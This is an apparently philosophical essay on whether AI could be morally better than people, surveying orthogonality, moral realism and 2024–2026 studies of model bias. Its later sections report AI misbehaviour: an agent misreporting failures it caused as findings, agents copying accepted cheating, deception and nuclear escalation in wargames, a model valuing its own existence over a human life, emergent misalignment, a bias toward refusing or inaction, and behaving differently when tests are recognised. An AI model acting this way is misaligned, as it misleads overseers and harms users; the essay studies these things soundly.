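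The thesis fits David Hume's account of motivation in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). Hume thought that people use reason to learn what is true and what causes what, but need a desire to give them a goal. Reasoning can undermine a desire that rests on a mistake, as when a thirsty man learns that his glass contains petrol. It cannot show that any other desire is false, because desires are neither true nor false.

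Bostrom's thesis does not depend on Hume being right, because he uses "intelligence" to mean something like skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. A machine might have all of that and still lack whatever else it takes to grasp moral truth. This narrow definition makes the thesis easier to defend but less informative, because someone who thinks that full rationality includes moral insight can accept the thesis and say that Bostrom's machine isn't fully rational.

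In his section of *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019), the roboticist Alan Winfield describes his simple robots, which predict the consequences of their own and others' actions. He and a colleague turned an ethical robot into a competitive or an aggressive one by changing less than one line of code, because a few lines held all its ethical rules. Nobody can point to such a line in a neural network, so the experiment illustrates the thesis but doesn't show that it holds for every kind of mind.

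The thesis concerns which combinations of intelligence and values are possible, not which are likely. Nearly every machine that learns from human writing may end up with roughly human values, and the thesis would still be true. It also allows for a brilliant machine with excellent values. It therefore counts only against the idea that intelligence guarantees goodness. Dietrich never relied on that idea, since he wanted sympathy as well as intelligence.

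### Arguments that reason leads to morality

Immanuel Kant gave reason a larger role than Hume did. His *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) gives the example of a man who borrows money on a promise he knows he can't keep. If everyone in need did this, nobody would believe such promises, so the man can't consistently want everyone to act on his principle. Kant held that this test binds every being that can reason, and a machine that reasoned well enough would presumably see that it was bound.

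In "The Singularity" (2010), David Chalmers reasoned that if fully rational beings are fully moral, and if intelligence brings rationality, then an "intelligence explosion", in which machines design ever more intelligent machines, should also produce a "morality explosion". He pointed out that both conditions are open to doubt.

A machine could follow Kant's argument and still borrow money on a false promise to repay it, knowing that others won't do the same. To be moved by the argument, it would have to accept that it may act only on principles it could want everyone to follow, and Humeans deny that reason alone can make it accept this. The test also permits some odd principles, since a machine that wants paperclips can consistently want everyone to make them. Another of Kant's formulas, which forbids treating people merely as means, would rule out taking their property without consent to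 make paperclips, but he needed more than consistency to justify it.

Steve Petersen's "Superintelligence as Superethical" (2017) argues that nobody can write a complex goal such as human flourishing in code, so a machine with that kind of goal would have to learn it. To learn it, the machine would have to reason about what its goals should be, looking for a coherent set. Petersen adds that there is no sharp line between one agent's goals and another's, and that this would be especially clear to a superintelligence. Its reasoning might therefore take everyone's goals into account, which would make it ethical reasoning.

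This argument doesn't apply to the paperclip machine, because its goal isn't complex. A machine could also learn what people want, as an advertiser does, without wanting them to have it. And an agent's goals can still be coherent after it has discarded other people's goals. Petersen claims only that the outcome might be less bad than Bostrom fears, which seems right.

Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon objected in 2022 that warnings about superintelligence use the word "intelligence" in two senses. To outwit humanity at everything, a machine would need general intelligence, which includes the ability to ask whether a goal is worth having. But they argued that the orthogonality thesis is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, the skill of reaching whatever goal one has. On their view, a machine able to take over the world could also question whether making paperclips is a worthwhile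 goal.

A machine that wanted only to make paperclips could ask whether they were worth making and decide that they were. It would have to judge the goal by its own values, and those concern only paperclips, so it would have nothing to correct the goal with. A mother who asks herself whether she loves her son too much still loves him as she asks, but she has other values, such as fairness to her daughter, that may change her mind. Intelligence probably helps most in a mind like hers, which starts with many partly decent values and can use some of them to correct others. More intelligence should make such a mind better at finding the conflicts.

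### What moral realism would add

If moral realism is true, a powerful reasoner might discover the moral truths. Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, compares this with mathematics, where a person, an AI and an extraterrestrial would all reach the same result if their proofs were correct. She thinks realism would give people and AI a "decent chance" of agreeing about values. But she says that recognizing an obligation doesn't compel anyone to act on it, since people break moral laws all the time, unlike physical ones.

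The issue therefore involves two questions. The first is whether there are independent moral truths. The second is whether sincere moral judgment necessarily brings with it "at least a minimal motivation". Motivational internalists, as Lu defines the view, say it does, and externalists disagree. Philosophers answer the two questions in every combination.

| | Moral judgment brings motivation | Moral judgment leaves motivation open |
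|---|---|---|
| **Realism** | A machine that learns the moral truth is moved by it, at least a little | A machine can learn the moral truth and ignore it |
| **Anti-realism** | A machine is moved by whatever values it accepts, but there is no independent truth to lead it to good ones | A machine can know exactly what people's values require and not care |

(Constructivists belong in the top row here if they think all rational agents would agree on the same morality, and in the bottom row if they think only human beings would.)

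Only in the top-left box would better values come mostly from greater intelligence. Even there, machines would be morally superior only if their kind of intelligence were good at finding moral truths and the resulting motivation were strong enough to override competing motives. A person who knows he ought to get up may feel some motivation to do so and still stay in bed. In the other three boxes, machines could still be better than people, but their builders would have to supply the missing motive, the missing standard or both.

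Sekatskaya argues that if moral realism is true, an AI that is a genuine moral agent will align with the objective values whatever its designers want. This is hard to reconcile with her view that a free agent can knowingly do wrong. She also draws the less comfortable conclusion that an AI would have a duty to disobey if it discovered that a company's list of values conflicted with the true ones. Someone who accepts the superiority claim should probably welcome that conclusion.

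She also considers how AI might come to share human values if realism is false. Sharks and dolphins evolved similar shapes because both move through water, and perhaps any intelligent social beings would arrive at similar rules because they face the same problems of cooperation. Her example is a rule against killing members of one's own group. As with Hall's cooperating machines, this would protect people only if they were in the group and still had something to offer it.

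An AI able to rewrite itself might delete its concern for people. Sekatskaya replies with a thought experiment about a "Psychopathy Pill" that would make people stop caring about babies. People who care about babies would refuse the pill even if someone offered to pay them, and an AI that truly cared about people would likewise keep its concern. This is a good argument, but it applies to any values, so the paperclip machine would refuse a pill that made it care about babies. The argument can explain how good values might last once a machine has them, but not how the machine would get them.

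### Do ethicists behave better than other people?

If moral reasoning alone improved conduct, ethics professors should behave better than their colleagues. Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust tested this in "The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors" (2014) by surveying 198 ethics professors, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other departments at American universities. They asked about behavior such as voting, eating meat, giving to charity, donating blood and organs, answering students' emails and keeping in touch with one's mother. For some of these, they could also check what the professors actually did.

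Ethicists had stricter opinions on some issues but did not behave clearly better on any. About 60% of them said that regularly eating the meat of mammals was morally bad, compared with 45% of other philosophers and 19% of professors in other departments. But 37% of the ethicists said they had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, compared with 33% of the other philosophers and 45% of the professors in other departments. More than four in five professors in every group said it was bad not to answer students' emails consistently. Rust and Schwitzgebel then sent them emails that appeared to come from students, and the ethicists' response rate didn't differ from the others' by more than chance would explain.

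Philipp Schönegger and Johannes Wagner repeated the survey with 417 professors in German-speaking countries in 2019. Ethicists again behaved no better on most issues, although this time they reported eating less meat. An experiment with students suggests that arguments can change behavior. Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer (2020) had some students read and discuss an article about the ethics of eating meat, and others an article about charity. The share of campus meals containing meat fell from 52% to 45% in the first group and stayed at 52% in the second.

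These studies don't refute internalism, because an ethicist who thinks eating beef is wrong may feel some reluctance and still order the burger. The studies also don't compare more intelligent people with less intelligent ones. And ethicists may be better at arguing about morality without knowing more moral truths.

The lesson for machines depends largely on why the ethicists fall short. If appetite and habit get in the way, a machine without them might do what it concluded was right. Alejandro Rosas, another contributor to Poulsen and colleagues, thinks people mostly know the moral norms and break them out of selfishness or favoritism, so a machine without these temptations could have what Kant called a holy will, which follows the moral law spontaneously. But an ethicist who lost her taste for burgers would still have her concern for cows, while a machine might lack both the taste and the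 concern.

### Better by whose standard?

In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018) argue that machines can be morally better than people only if there is a standard of moral truth to judge them by, and that every account of how people know moral truths faces serious objections. If a machine discovered moral truths that nobody had known before, people would have to accept "on faith" that it was better than they were. Consistency is a benefit only if the machine is consistently right. They point out that not everyone would agree that a self-driving car did the right thing if it went over a cliff, killing its one passenger, to save five people in another car.

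Formosa and Ryan reply in *Making Moral Machines* that "better" doesn't require moral realism. Suppose a driver has a split second to choose between hitting a tree, which would kill him, and hitting a child. He can only act on instinct, whereas a computer might have time to weigh the moral considerations. They think it is better to weigh them before making a life-and-death choice, and plenty of anti-realists would agree. But this shows only that the computer's procedure is better, because it could weigh everything carefully and still give weight to the wrong things.

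They also argue that people disagree about morality less than it seems, since killing people for fun is wrong under every plausible theory, and people broadly agree about much of medical ethics and the laws of war. Rosas makes a similar point about human rights, which few people would dismiss as a fiction merely because philosophers can't agree on their foundations. Susan and Michael Anderson, who design ethical machines, would let a machine act alone only in areas where people agree about what is right. Erica Neely says that people don't wait for certainty before acting, and that machines will also have to do the best they can. She doesn't expect machines to be much better or worse than people at moral thinking, though they might keep more of the relevant factors in view.

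These replies work well for conduct but less well for moral knowledge. Everyone agrees that a building inspector shouldn't take bribes, so we could tell that a machine inspector that never took one was better in that respect. But the hope that machines will rise above human ideologies mainly concerns questions on which people disagree, such as how much to tax the rich or what a country owes to refugees. On those questions, existing consensus can't show that the machine is right, and the Andersons' rule would keep it from acting.

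### A standard above humanity, or one that grows out of human life

In *Raising good robots*, an essay for Aeon, the philosopher Regina Rini (2017) describes two views of where moral standards come from. On what she calls the Celestial view, morality is above human nature and applies to anything that can make choices. She counts among its supporters Plato, Kant and the utilitarian Henry Sidgwick, who wanted people to justify their actions from the point of view of the universe. On the Organic view, which she traces from Aristotle through Hume to Bernard Williams, morality grows out of how humans live, and other kinds of beings might have a different morality.

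The Celestial view allows for machines that are morally better than people, but Rini doubts that people would tolerate them. She imagines a driverless car taking two children to school. Three other children step into the road, and the car saves them by swerving into a flooded ditch, where its passengers drown. If the machine is right, the parents' horror comes from an evolved attachment to their own children. But the parents can't tell whether its moral judgment is better than theirs or badly wrong. A machine might be as careful to avoid damaging sofas as people are to avoid hurting babies, for a reason nobody can follow. Rini concludes that people would switch such machines off, and so would never let them become much better than people.

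The car's choice follows from utilitarianism, not from the Celestial view itself. Many Kantians would object to killing two children to save three. Rini is also a little too pessimistic about what people can come to recognize. In 1792 the philosopher Thomas Taylor mocked Mary Wollstonecraft's case for women's rights in *A Vindication of the Rights of Brutes*, which used similar reasoning to defend animal rights. He thought animal rights were absurd, but many people now accept rights for both women and animals. They changed their minds because others gave them reasons they could follow step by step. A machine might be able to do the same, though the sofas would remain a problem if no such steps existed.

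Rini compares the difficulty with a move that AlphaGo, Google's Go-playing program, made against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Some experts thought move 37 was a mistake, but the program won. Lu draws a more hopeful lesson from AlphaGo. Professional players began to study its moves and took them as a sign that it understood the game. Lu thinks people could also credit an AI with an ethics of its own if it worked out moral principles for itself, intended to act on them and revised them when they conflicted. Lu denies that current models qualify, because they adjust to external rewards. However, children also learn much of their morality that way. The players studied AlphaGo's moves because it kept winning, but there is no agreed way to tell whether one moral principle is better than another.

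On the Organic view, the problem with the superiority claim is that a morality suited to robots, which aren't born and don't grow old, might not suit people. Asking whether a good robot is better than a good person would be like asking whether a good oak is better than a good salmon. People could train robots to share human morality instead. A robot surgeon would have to understand why a pianist might rather die than lose her hand. But Rini thinks anyone who takes the Organic view seriously should expect a robot's morality to differ from ours. In an interview with YFile, York University's news site, she imagined a self-aware robot concluding that its moral code "was primarily designed to serve" people.

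Rini assumed that robots would share neither human biology nor human culture. The assumption about culture looks much weaker than it did in 2017, because current models learn from human writing. And even if robots have their own standards for living well, the pianist needs the surgeon to treat her well by human standards. A robot could do that better or worse than a human surgeon would.

### The babysitting robot

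Adam Keiper and Ari Schulman think that even a machine with human standards would need more than intelligence to apply them. In The New Atlantis' *The Problem with ‘Friendly’ Artificial Intelligence*, a reply to Charles Rubin's *Machine Morality and Human Responsibility* (2011), they criticize the approach of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of friendly AI. Yudkowsky wanted machines that do what people ask without causing involuntary pain, death or bodily alteration, or violating anyone's personal environment. Keiper and Schulman imagine such a robot looking after a child who asks for a bowl of ice cream. The request breaks none of the rules, but too much fat and sugar is bad for children, and so is too little fat. The child may have skipped dinner, or may be very sad. If he starts eating without permission, the robot has to decide whether to stop him and how much force to use.

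Suppose the robot can predict everything. It predicts that ice cream will give the child twenty minutes of delight and spoil his dinner, and that a refusal will bring ten minutes of tears and some practice in taking no for an answer. It still has to compare these outcomes. Suppose the delight is worth 4, the spoiled dinner −2 and the tears −1, so saying yes scores 2. If the practice is worth 2, saying no scores 1, and the child gets his ice cream. If the practice is worth 5, saying no scores 4, and the robot refuses. Two parents could agree on every prediction and still disagree about the answer because they value the outcomes differently. Keiper and Schulman say that moral inquiry consists precisely of this debate about how to value outcomes.

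Better prediction would settle more than they acknowledge. If it turned out that refusing children ice cream does nothing to teach them patience, the stricter parent would lose the reason for scoring it at 5. The robot could also predict what the parents would decide if they were at home, and do that. A constructivist might go further and have the robot predict what suitable people would agree to, but someone would first have to decide whether those people include the child.

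Keiper and Schulman conclude that moral reasoning will always be "essential but unfinished", because more than two thousand years of ethics have produced no consensus and because good things conflict. The lack of consensus is weak evidence about what a superintelligence could do, since some problems in mathematics also stayed open for centuries before being solved. Conflicts between good things are better evidence, but some have answers. If a lifeguard can reach only one of two drowning swimmers, she may save either. The other's death is a terrible loss, but it doesn't mean her moral reasoning is unfinished. Their claim is most convincing about new situations. People keep inventing things and ways of living that earlier moral thinkers never considered, and a world full of intelligent machines would presumably produce more of them.

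Some people can be much better than others at an unfinished task, such as medicine. Keiper and Schulman are arguing against an infallible machine, and they are right that nobody could guarantee one without first solving all of ethics. But the superiority claim requires only a machine that does better than people. Parents leave their children with a sixteen-year-old babysitter who hasn't solved ethics either, partly because she will phone them if she isn't sure, and partly because they can ask her afterwards what happened.

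## Are today's AI systems free of human ideologies and vices?

By 2026, AI models had a record to judge them by. A bad record can't refute the claim that advanced machines would be morally better than people, because that claim is about machines more advanced than these. But Dietrich and Hall expect machines to be better largely because machines did not evolve, and today's chatbots did not evolve either. If not having evolved were enough, today's models would already be free of partisanship and favoritism.

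### Political leanings

In June 2026, The Washington Post asked six AI models more than two dozen political questions, on matters such as the death penalty and taxes on the wealthy, and told them to answer each in no more than 30 words (Schaul, 2026, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*). A reporter checked whether each answer contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers and only right-leaning arguments in one. According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro gave only left-leaning arguments in 70% of its answers. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 7% and presented both sides in the rest.

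A spokesman for Anthropic objected that the test doesn't reflect how most people use Claude, which usually has more room for context. The thirty-word limit may well have pushed models into picking a side. But Gemini gave both sides in the same space, so the limit can't explain why the models differed so much.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) instead tests whether models give equally thorough and helpful answers to opposite political sides. Researchers gave models 1,350 pairs of requests, with each pair approaching the same topic from opposite sides, for example Democratic and Republican health policy. Another model then judged the answers. Four companies appear in both tests, though with different models.

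| Company | Even-handedness score, Anthropic's test, 2025 | Answers with only left-leaning arguments, the Post's test, 2026, from The Decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 97% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 7% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| xAI | 96% (Grok 4) | 40% (Grok 4.3) |
| Anthropic | 95% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 43% (Claude Opus 4.8) |
| OpenAI | 89% (GPT-5) | 80% (GPT-5.5) |

The companies rank in the same order in both columns, but the gaps between them differ greatly. xAI and Google are one point apart in the first test and 33 points apart in the second. A model may help both sides equally well but still lean one way when asked what should happen, just as a professional speechwriter can write equally well for either party and still vote for one of them.

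These models have an ideology at most in the neutral sense. GPT-5.5 favored a single-payer health system, but nothing in the Post's test suggests that this view serves the model's interests or that the model would hold it despite evidence against it. Leaning left also isn't always a mistake. The Decoder notes that some of the right-leaning positions in the test conflict with scientific consensus or human rights. Only Gemini offered an argument for conquering new territory for its resources, which made it more balanced than the other models but hardly more moral. The death penalty is a better example of a one-sided answer, because GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek both argued against a punishment that most Americans have supported for decades.

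### Owners and governments

Older evidence suggests that a model's leanings depend partly on who made it. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024), Maarten Buyl and colleagues asked a range of models to describe prominent political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations. How favorable the descriptions were varied with the part of the world the model came from and, for the same model, with the language used. If a model's ideology changes when the user switches from English to Chinese, it probably comes at least partly from the texts in each language, not only from the company's decisions.

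Companies can also try to change a model's politics on purpose. In early July 2025, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, instructed its chatbot Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. On 8 July, Grok praised Hitler on the social network X and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted the posts and withdrew the instruction. It later blamed an update, live for 16 hours, that had made Grok echo the posts it was replying to, including extremist ones. Days after the "MechaHitler" posts, people noticed that a new version, Grok 4, was looking up Musk's opinions before answering questions about Israel and the Palestinians.

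On 23 July President Trump signed an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which told federal agencies to buy only truth-seeking, ideologically neutral language models. Its examples of ideological bias came from the left, such as diversity, equity and inclusion. Schaul reports that Democrats feared the order would tilt AI to the right. Fortune (2025) presented the bias test Anthropic published that November as a response to the same political fight.

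So far, neither owners nor the government seem to have changed the models' politics much. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* tested seven chatbots with political quizzes and found that only Grok had changed noticeably as politics in Washington shifted. But even Grok gave more left-leaning than right-leaning answers in the Post's test. Arya, which the right-wing social network Gab says it built on conservative principles, also favored left-leaning answers, by twelve to one. Owners may have more success with single issues. On trans rights, Grok took an exclusively right-leaning position that matches Musk's, and The Decoder infers that somebody at xAI intervened.

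Even a perfectly balanced model would not necessarily have risen above ideology. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) scores bias by comparing an answer with two sample texts, one left-wing and one right-wing, and counts the answer as balanced if it falls between them. In 1850, with one text for slavery and one against it, this method would have counted an answer between the two as balanced. Even-handedness is useful in a reference source, and people seem to want it from chatbots. In a survey of 10,000 Americans, researchers at Stanford and Dartmouth found that people preferred neutral answers even to answers that matched their own party's views, but a machine meant to settle ideological conflicts would sometimes have to tell which side is right.

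### Who is asking?

These tests mostly assume that a model would give the same answer to anyone. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) checked this with six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. It compared the models' answers with those of Democrats and Republicans on 500 survey questions where the two groups disagree most. The models were closer to the Democrats on 70–77% of the questions. When the person asking began with "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question", that fell to 14–43%. When the person claimed to be a progressive Democrat, it rose only to 85–93%.

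Törnberg and Schimmel also asked the models which answer the person asking wanted to hear. When that person gave no introduction, the models picked the Democratic answer 75% of the time. When asked separately who the person probably was, the models named a researcher, a pollster or an academic in 94% of replies. The models may therefore have leaned left in earlier tests partly because they took the tester for a left-leaning academic.

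The models that leaned furthest left at the start also moved furthest right for the Republican. Törnberg and Schimmel take this as a sign that the models were accommodating the listener, but it is weaker evidence than it looks, because if all six models ended up in roughly the same place, the ones that started furthest left would have had furthest to go. The size of the shift is more convincing. A person with firm left-wing views would not give most of them up on hearing that a Republican was listening. Someone who did would seem either to have no settled views or to have a habit of telling people what they want to hear. That habit would be a vice, and arguably a worse one than leaning left. But a model might also have read the introduction as a request to answer from a Republican's point of view, in which case the shift would not be evidence of either.

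*Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) tested eight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models in 14 languages and 300 configurations of the same political questionnaire. Most of the models leaned left and libertarian on average, but the results varied considerably with the wording of the instructions, the language and the answer format.

Evidence of a vice has to come from many situations, and preferably from conduct as well as opinions. The ethics professors' opinions were a poor guide to how they behaved. A model's stated opinions are even weaker evidence of its conduct, because its developer has probably trained it on questions very like the tester's. A tester will usually learn more about whether a model is biased by giving it something to decide than by asking its opinion.

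### Favoritism

People already ask models to judge whose work is better. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen answer 620 questions that American doctors had asked while treating patients. The same models then ranked all the answers without being told who had written them. To separate favoritism from real quality, the researchers compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave it. Every model ranked its own answers higher than the others did, by 1.22 places on average.

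The models' bias toward their own answers shrank slightly, by about a tenth of a place, when the researchers revealed who had written each answer, so loyalty doesn't quite explain it. A simpler explanation is that a model judges answers by the same standards it uses to write them. Even so, a model shouldn't judge its own answers against others.

Models can also miss faults in their own work. Epoch AI, a research group, gives them tasks from its staff's jobs and marks the results as it would an employee's. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the October 2026 round, in which GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but limited the length of their output so tightly that 22% of the runs produced no answer. Astra then reported the failures as a key finding about those models, although its own setup had caused them. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra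 at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models tested in November met Epoch's standard for its employees.

Researchers had separately tested whether earlier models favored AI work over human work. In *AI-AI Bias* (2024), Walter Laurito and colleagues gave models pairs of descriptions of the same product or scientific paper, one by a person and one by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and asked them to choose a product or paper. The models mostly chose the one with the AI's description. For products that GPT-4 had described, they did so about 89% of the time, compared with about 36% for human judges. Laurito and colleagues warned that AI agents with economic power could end up discriminating against humans in general.

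The evidence doesn't show that models prefer AI-written text because they think of themselves as a group. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reanalyzed the data and found that models shared a liking for AI-written text but gave no detectable extra credit to their own. Ansari and colleagues did find an extra preference for a model's own answers, which partly conflicts with that result, though the two studies used different models and tasks. Ansari and colleagues also cite an experiment in which long answers kept their high scores even after researchers matched them with unrelated questions, so some of the apparent preference for AI writing may be a preference for length. Whatever the reason, a job applicant who writes her own short letter is still harmed if she loses to a chatbot's long one.

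Models have also picked up tribalism from human writing, even though they did not evolve in tribes. Tiancheng Hu and colleagues, in *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases* (2024), had 77 models complete sentences beginning with "We are" or "They are". The "we" sentences were 93% more likely to be positive, and the "they" sentences were 115% more likely to be negative. Nearly all the models trained only to predict text showed this bias, much as people do. Only some of the models trained further to be helpful assistants showed it.

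### Moral choices

Some biases are stronger in models than in people. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder, 2025) compared how 285 Americans and models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, responded to 22 dilemmas. The models were more likely than the people to recommend doing nothing when both acting and not acting had moral drawbacks. In a second study, most of the models also tended to answer "no" however the question was worded, while people did not. Such a model might answer "no" if a nurse asked whether to report a colleague, and also if she asked whether to keep quiet.

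These models were more swayed by wording than people were, whereas Lu expected a superintelligence to correct for such effects. Cheung and colleagues compared models before and after the training that turns them into chatbots, and concluded that this training was the likely source of the bias, so it probably didn't come from human writing. A developer who wants a cautious assistant can presumably end up with one that is cautious about everything, including things that somebody ought to do.

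Mantas Mazeika and colleagues, in *Utility Engineering* (2025), had models choose repeatedly between pairs of outcomes. If a model chose to save one person from one country about as often as ten people from another, they inferred that it valued the first life ten times as much. By this method, GPT-4o valued one Japanese life about as much as ten American lives. It also valued its own existence above the life of a middle-class American. The preferences of larger models were more consistent with one another than those of smaller ones, which might suggest that the models have values and aren't answering at random.

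Few people would endorse these rankings, and they don't look like ordinary human prejudice, since an American company made GPT-4o and American writers probably contributed more to its training than Japanese ones. A machine could apparently be free of a common human bias and have an unfamiliar one instead. But the method forces a choice. When Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell repeated the comparison of nationalities in 2025 with a neutral option, GPT-4o mostly took it. The rankings may therefore reflect slight preferences that would never affect what GPT-4o did if it could refuse to choose, although a machine that allots hospital beds can't always refuse.

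### Crises, cheating and faulty code

Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated games, described in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026). Each turn, both sides announced an intention and then secretly chose an action from a list that ran from total surrender to all-out nuclear war. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons, or went further, in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. No model chose any of the eight concessions on the list, even when losing badly.

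Arkin hoped that a robot without fear would be slower to shoot. These models presumably felt no fear, but GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in 17% of games without a deadline and in every game with one. Models also deceived each other. When little was at stake, Claude did what it had announced 84% of the time, which built trust, but once the fighting went nuclear, it usually acted more aggressively than it had announced.

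People also lie in games, and bluffing at poker isn't considered dishonest. Payne's game always had a winner and allowed players to announce one thing and do another, so the models may have just been playing well. No people took part, so the experiment can't show that they would have done better. But Payne cites a 2024 experiment by Max Lamparth and colleagues in which models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. States have also not used nuclear weapons in war since 1945, even though several have faced deadlines.

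Hall based his hopes for machine cooperation on a gentler game, the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In an earlier study, Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros had models make nearly 32,000 decisions in this game. Google's Gemini exploited partners who cooperated, while OpenAI's models kept cooperating even with hostile opponents and did badly as a result. Hall thought machines would do well by being cooperative but hard to cheat. Neither company's models quite played that way, though Claude's flexible play came closer.

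Agents can also learn bad conduct from each other. In 2026, Sumer Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 AI coding agents using six leading models. EconoTimes' *Harvard Job-Market Paper Finds AI Agents Copy Accepted Cheating Solutions at 94%* (2026) reports that 94% of agents that saw a cheating solution gain acceptance then copied one. They kept cheating on new problems, and even after somebody rejected their work. Plenty of people would do the same where cheating was rewarded, but advocates of the superiority claim expect machines to do better. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Business Scores Rose as AI Teams' Ethics Lagged* (2026) describes 12 simulated consulting and software tasks in which organizations of AI agents raised their business scores but fell behind on ethics. Dividing a job may make it easier for each agent to leave the ethics to another, as it does for people.

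In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues produced something closer to a bad character. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding exercises in which an assistant put security flaws into a user's program without mentioning them, then asked it open-ended questions unrelated to code. About 20% of its answers to a selected set of questions were malicious, including claims that AI should enslave human beings. The original GPT-4o never gave such answers. The effect disappeared when the training examples used the same faulty code but the user asked for it for a security class.

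So the harm came from writing the code behind the user's back, not from the code itself. One plausible explanation is that GPT-4o had learned from human writing what kind of character sabotages people who trust it, and the exercises taught it to play that character generally. Its ordinary good behavior had kept human vices out of use without removing them. Researchers at OpenAI later found that training on a few hundred harmless examples was enough to restore a model's good behavior. That is reassuring, but it also suggests that neither the good behavior nor the bad was very settled, and good behavior that depends on recent training is not virtue.

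### Where models do better

Models sometimes behave better than people. In the study by Cheung and colleagues, they were more altruistic than the Americans when self-interest conflicted with the common good. Models give up nothing by being altruistic because they have no money of their own, but a person asking for advice may well benefit from an adviser with no financial stake.

AI systems can also be more consistent than people. When Anthropic checked its political bias test, GPT-5 agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 92% of judgments of even-handedness, whereas human raters in a similar exercise agreed with each other on 85%. Agreement doesn't show that either model was right, because models built in similar ways can make the same errors. But Claude did score its own answers slightly below those of Gemini and Grok, though it might have been expected to favor its own.

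Not all models favor their own work. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) found three models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4 Fast, that were good at recognizing better answers and showed little bias towards their own. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was also good at recognizing better answers but marked its own down. Someone who used Claude to choose between its own treatment plan and another would still get a distorted result.

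The best-known evidence that models respond patiently comes from medicine. John Ayers and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT answer 195 questions that doctors had already answered on a public forum. Health professionals who didn't know which answers were which preferred the chatbot's in 79% of their evaluations. They rated 45% of its answers as empathetic or very empathetic, compared with 5% of the doctors'. The chatbot's answers were about four times as long, and the doctors were volunteers who may have been replying between appointments. People seeking medical advice may not care why a chatbot has more time for them, but they have good reason to care whether its advice is correct, and kind wording can make bad advice easier to believe.

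Training has also reduced some biases. Hu and colleagues found much less hostility towards "them" in models trained on carefully chosen data. According to Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025), OpenAI announced in October 2025 that its own tests had found less political bias in GPT-5 than in any of its earlier models. The company Writer made its model Palmyra x6 by further training an existing one, GLM-5.2. *Palmyra x6 Technical Report* (2026) reports that the new model gives both sides on 80% of hot-button questions and is more even-handed than GLM-5.2.

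A company is not the ideal judge of its own product, and progress on one test doesn't always carry over to another. GPT-5.5, released after OpenAI announced its improvement, had the strongest lean in the Post's test. But the results from Hu and colleagues, which did not come from a company testing its own product, point the same way as OpenAI's. Developers seem able to reduce these biases when they try.

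### More advanced machines

The evidence counts against the simplest version of the superiority claim, that machines escape human vices just because they didn't evolve. Every model discussed here learned from human writing, and many favor their own work or cheat when cheating gives them an advantage. The evidence counts much less against machines that developers might build differently. A future system might learn mainly by acting in the world, or from writing chosen for its moral quality, and researchers can't find out how it would behave by testing GPT-4o.

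Waiting for models to become more capable doesn't look like a reliable solution. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias* found no significant link between how good a model was overall and how much it favored itself. This fits the orthogonality thesis, although a few years of models from a handful of companies are limited evidence about every possible mind.

In *Artificial Persons* (2026), the philosophers Howells-Whitaker and Lazar reach a similar conclusion about the sense of justice, by which they mean roughly the capacity to understand fair terms of cooperation and act on them. They don't think current AI systems have it or that future ones will develop it spontaneously, but they think developers may soon be able to build it in. If they are right, advanced machines could be fairer than today's, but only if someone deliberately makes them so.

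It may also become harder to tell whether anybody has succeeded. The models that Törnberg and Schimmel tested usually guessed that a researcher was asking, often because the questions were multiple choice. A more capable model should be better at recognizing a test, and if it behaves differently when it recognizes one, a good result will be weaker evidence of how it behaves outside tests.

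## Does moral progress depend on people deliberating together?

Suppose a developer did build a machine that treated people well whether or not it recognized that it was being tested. According to the deliberation reply, moral progress could still fail if people left moral decisions to the machine. This reply has three versions, which are easy to confuse. Imagine a machine takes over setting the rules at a care home where the staff have always put residents to bed at six.

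On the epistemic version, the machine needs to hear from the residents, because people who are wronged have evidence that others lack. The staff think an early bedtime is restful, but a resident knows what it is like to lie awake for four hours every evening. On the constitutive version, progress partly consists in people understanding one another and justifying themselves to one another. If the machine moves bedtime from six to ten and the staff never grasp why the earlier bedtime was degrading, the home has a better rule but has made only part of the progress it could have. On the practical version, change that people have not accepted does not last, so the staff will go back to six once the machine stops checking.

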